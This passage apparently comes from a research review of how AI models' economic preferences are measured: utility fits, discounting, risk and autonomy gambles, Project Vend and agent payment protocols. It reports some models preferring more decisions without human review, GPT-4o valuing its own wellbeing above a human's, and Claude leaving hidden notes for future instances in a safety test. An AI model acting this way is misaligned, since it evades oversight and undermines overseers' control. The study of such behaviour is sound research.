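Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would form one a quarter of the time. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

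Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a·ln N + b to the utility of N units of a good, and some of the resulting rankings were disturbing. The curves implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had forced the model to favour some countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral answer, the model chose it every time.

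The ten-to-one figure could come from a very slight preference. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b1 − b2)/a). With a at 0.1, saving ten times as many lives adds 0.23 to utility, so a difference of 0.23 in b between two countries gives an exchange rate of ten to one. A model whose choices depended little on the number of lives could therefore seem to have extreme values while being almost indifferent between the countries. The neutral answers don't prove indifference either. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny a preference when asked directly and still show it across many choices.

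Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries' answers. Even with instructions optimised to make them answer like people from a particular country, the models' answers were on average 1.9 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

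Newer models choose much more consistently, at least on simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They reworded the question in 68 ways and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. This amount hardly changed for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the choices together or one at a time.

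Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the models that choose more consistently simply calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger one. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so this kind of consistency is weak evidence that a model cares about the result.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven models. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the models' choices in new comparisons, but the paper reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to survey-style questions to predict the final round of economic games. The most consistent errors concerned the player's own monetary payoff, and the preference for that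 payoff matters most for whether an AI would accumulate wealth.

### How patient the models are

The discount factor is the assumption about AI owners that most needs testing. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. Their choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8 percent (GPT-5 mini) to 11.4 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

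These correspond to discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.9. The examples of unequal saving used 0.96 for people and 0.99 for AI systems, so the most patient model in this test was only about as patient as the people in those examples.

The answers were fairly robust to small changes in the prompt. In another test with six models, the researchers gave the user one of 36 names. The choice of model explained 98 percent of the variation in implied interest rates, and the name had no significant effect. But when the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted, 15 models applied it with 94 to 100 percent accuracy.

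An implied interest rate also depends on more than patience. A very patient user who can earn 5 percent at a bank should still take $100 now over $103 in a year. The models may have been applying ordinary financial advice, which would produce a moderate implied discount rate whatever their own preferences.

Another method gives very different numbers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire designed for people, in which the value today of a dollar that arrives in D days is

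1/(1 + kD)

The estimated discount rate, k, is about 0.013 for people and three to eight times lower for language models. At those rates, $100 received in a year is worth about $17 today to a person and between $39 and $63 to a model. These models look far more patient than people but far less patient than the models in *EconEvals*, for which the same $100 would be worth about $90 or more. The two studies tested different models, so the form of the question may explain only part of the gap between their results.

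The formula describes hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience fades as the delay gets longer. With k at 0.013, the first year of waiting removes 83 percent of a reward's value, and the second removes 45 percent of what is left. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. This curve fitted its choices closely, while a constant discount factor fitted them poorly.

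A hyperbolic saver may never carry out its plans, because it intends to be patient next year but is impatient again when next year comes. In the theoretical models where AI owners overtake people, the AI owners follow one unchanging saving rule for centuries. If a real AI owner discounted as GPT-4o did, a single discount factor would not accurately describe its saving, unless the AI could commit to a plan.

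Some models may not have a time preference at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for a user who needed the money within one to five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the later option about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

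*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Most models, including several trained to reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose and the delay shortened.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated how a typical person would choose. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, but imitating people would explain why the models' answers resemble human ones. None of these experiments gave a model wealth to carry from one year to the next, so they measure stated preferences about waiting, and nobody has yet measured how much an AI would save.

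### Risk and how much is enough

An owner's attitude to gambles gives some indication of how quickly extra wealth loses its value to that owner. An owner with linear utility would want at least $10 million to give up an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. One with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would accept about $8.7 million (√(5 × 15) million), or 13 percent less.

Mikaelson and colleagues offered models this gamble and smaller versions of it. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 percent of the average payoff at every scale. At the $10 million scale, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted about 8 percent less than the average payoff, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15 percent less, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent less. These four were less cautious with small sums. Logarithmic utility is therefore within the range of behavior observed, but no single utility curve fits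 all the models.

Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the tokens. In the token game, Kimi K3 would accept about 7.8 guaranteed tokens instead of the gamble when choosing for a person, but required 9.6 when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way in both cases. Some models' choices for themselves changed when the tokens stood for something an AI could use. Claude Opus 5, for instance, became more cautious when told that the tokens would decide how many extra processor cores it received.

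The models differed more sharply on autonomy. Mikaelson and colleagues let each model choose between making a guaranteed number of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. In one response, Claude Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14, saying it did not value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45.

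The models that gave the second pair of answers treated most of the scenarios as arithmetic, so their answers are not evidence of a desire for power. But an AI that automatically maximised any quantity it was presented with could accumulate resources just as effectively as one that wanted them.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all 12 of the mostly older models they tested disliked risk. They described each model's choice between investments with the score

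return − β·(standard deviation² + return²)

β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114 across models, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. A model at the low end would choose an investment that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 over one that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10. A model at the high end would choose the 5 percent investment.

The models never preferred an investment that was plainly worse, but adding a worse third option could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster then trained a small Llama model towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 in choices it had not seen before. This result and the experiments on risk-averse training by Dhoot and colleagues indicate that developers can, at least in narrow settings, choose the preferences that economic models take as given.

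None of these studies measured whether an AI's wants have a limit. Buchanan and Foster's formula assumes one, because it comes from a quadratic utility function that peaks at a return of 1/(2β). For the most cautious model, the peak would be a return of 44 percent, above which a higher return would lower its utility. The experiment did not test this limit, since no investment in it had an expected return above 18 percent.

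Mazeika and colleagues' logarithmic curves have no ceiling, but they describe how models value quantities of things in the world, such as lives, not what a model would buy for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues note that a model might refuse a gamble either because it dislikes risk or because it has no use for the larger prize, and their experiments cannot separate the two.

### AI systems with money to spend

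In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild distinguishes an agent that helps with a purchase from one that completes it. A user can ignore a bad shortlist, but an agent with authority to negotiate and pay can commit the user to a bad deal.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who asked, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money.

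Claude's instructions described it as the owner of the vending machine, but the money belonged to the people running the experiment. Anthropic reported many instances of bad judgement and no attempt by Claude to keep the takings. If an owner gave discounts to anyone who asked, its wealth would not grow faster than the rest of the economy, though better training could quickly remove that weakness.

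Companies have also built payment systems for agents. Under a protocol that Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy, and the seller can check the mandate. A system from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. In both cases the agent spends from the user's card or account and never owns the money.

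An AI could control digital currency that it can't legally own. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software pay for online services from a digital wallet, and whoever has the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. If an AI had the only copy of the key, a court might struggle to recover the money.

AI systems have used real money on behalf of principals and have given answers that sometimes look like preferences of their own. No AI kept income for itself in any of these trials or payment systems. This is to be expected, since people built the systems to spend other people's money, so it is little evidence of what an AI would do if it were allowed to keep some.

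Hadfield and Koh accept that language models can behave like the agents in economics textbooks, but point out that the models' training data includes those textbooks. They think there is too little evidence to model AI systems as if they were human. Economists know little about whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, how they revise them, or what they believe about the beliefs of others. Small differences from human behaviour could also grow when many agents trade with one another, and few tests cover such markets.

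Some of Hadfield and Koh's evidence quickly became outdated. They cite a 2024 result in which the best model did only 33 percent better than guessing on strategic reasoning. On the hardest scheduling problems in *EconEvals*, GPT-4o scored 3 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 90. Greater competence does not determine an AI's preferences, however, and Hadfield and Koh warn that these might change over time. An AI might even choose different preferences for its future self if doing so would better serve its present goals.

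In one reported safety test, Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. This resembles leaving a bequest, which would let an AI plan beyond its own replacement, although Claude had no wealth and was trying to pass on information.
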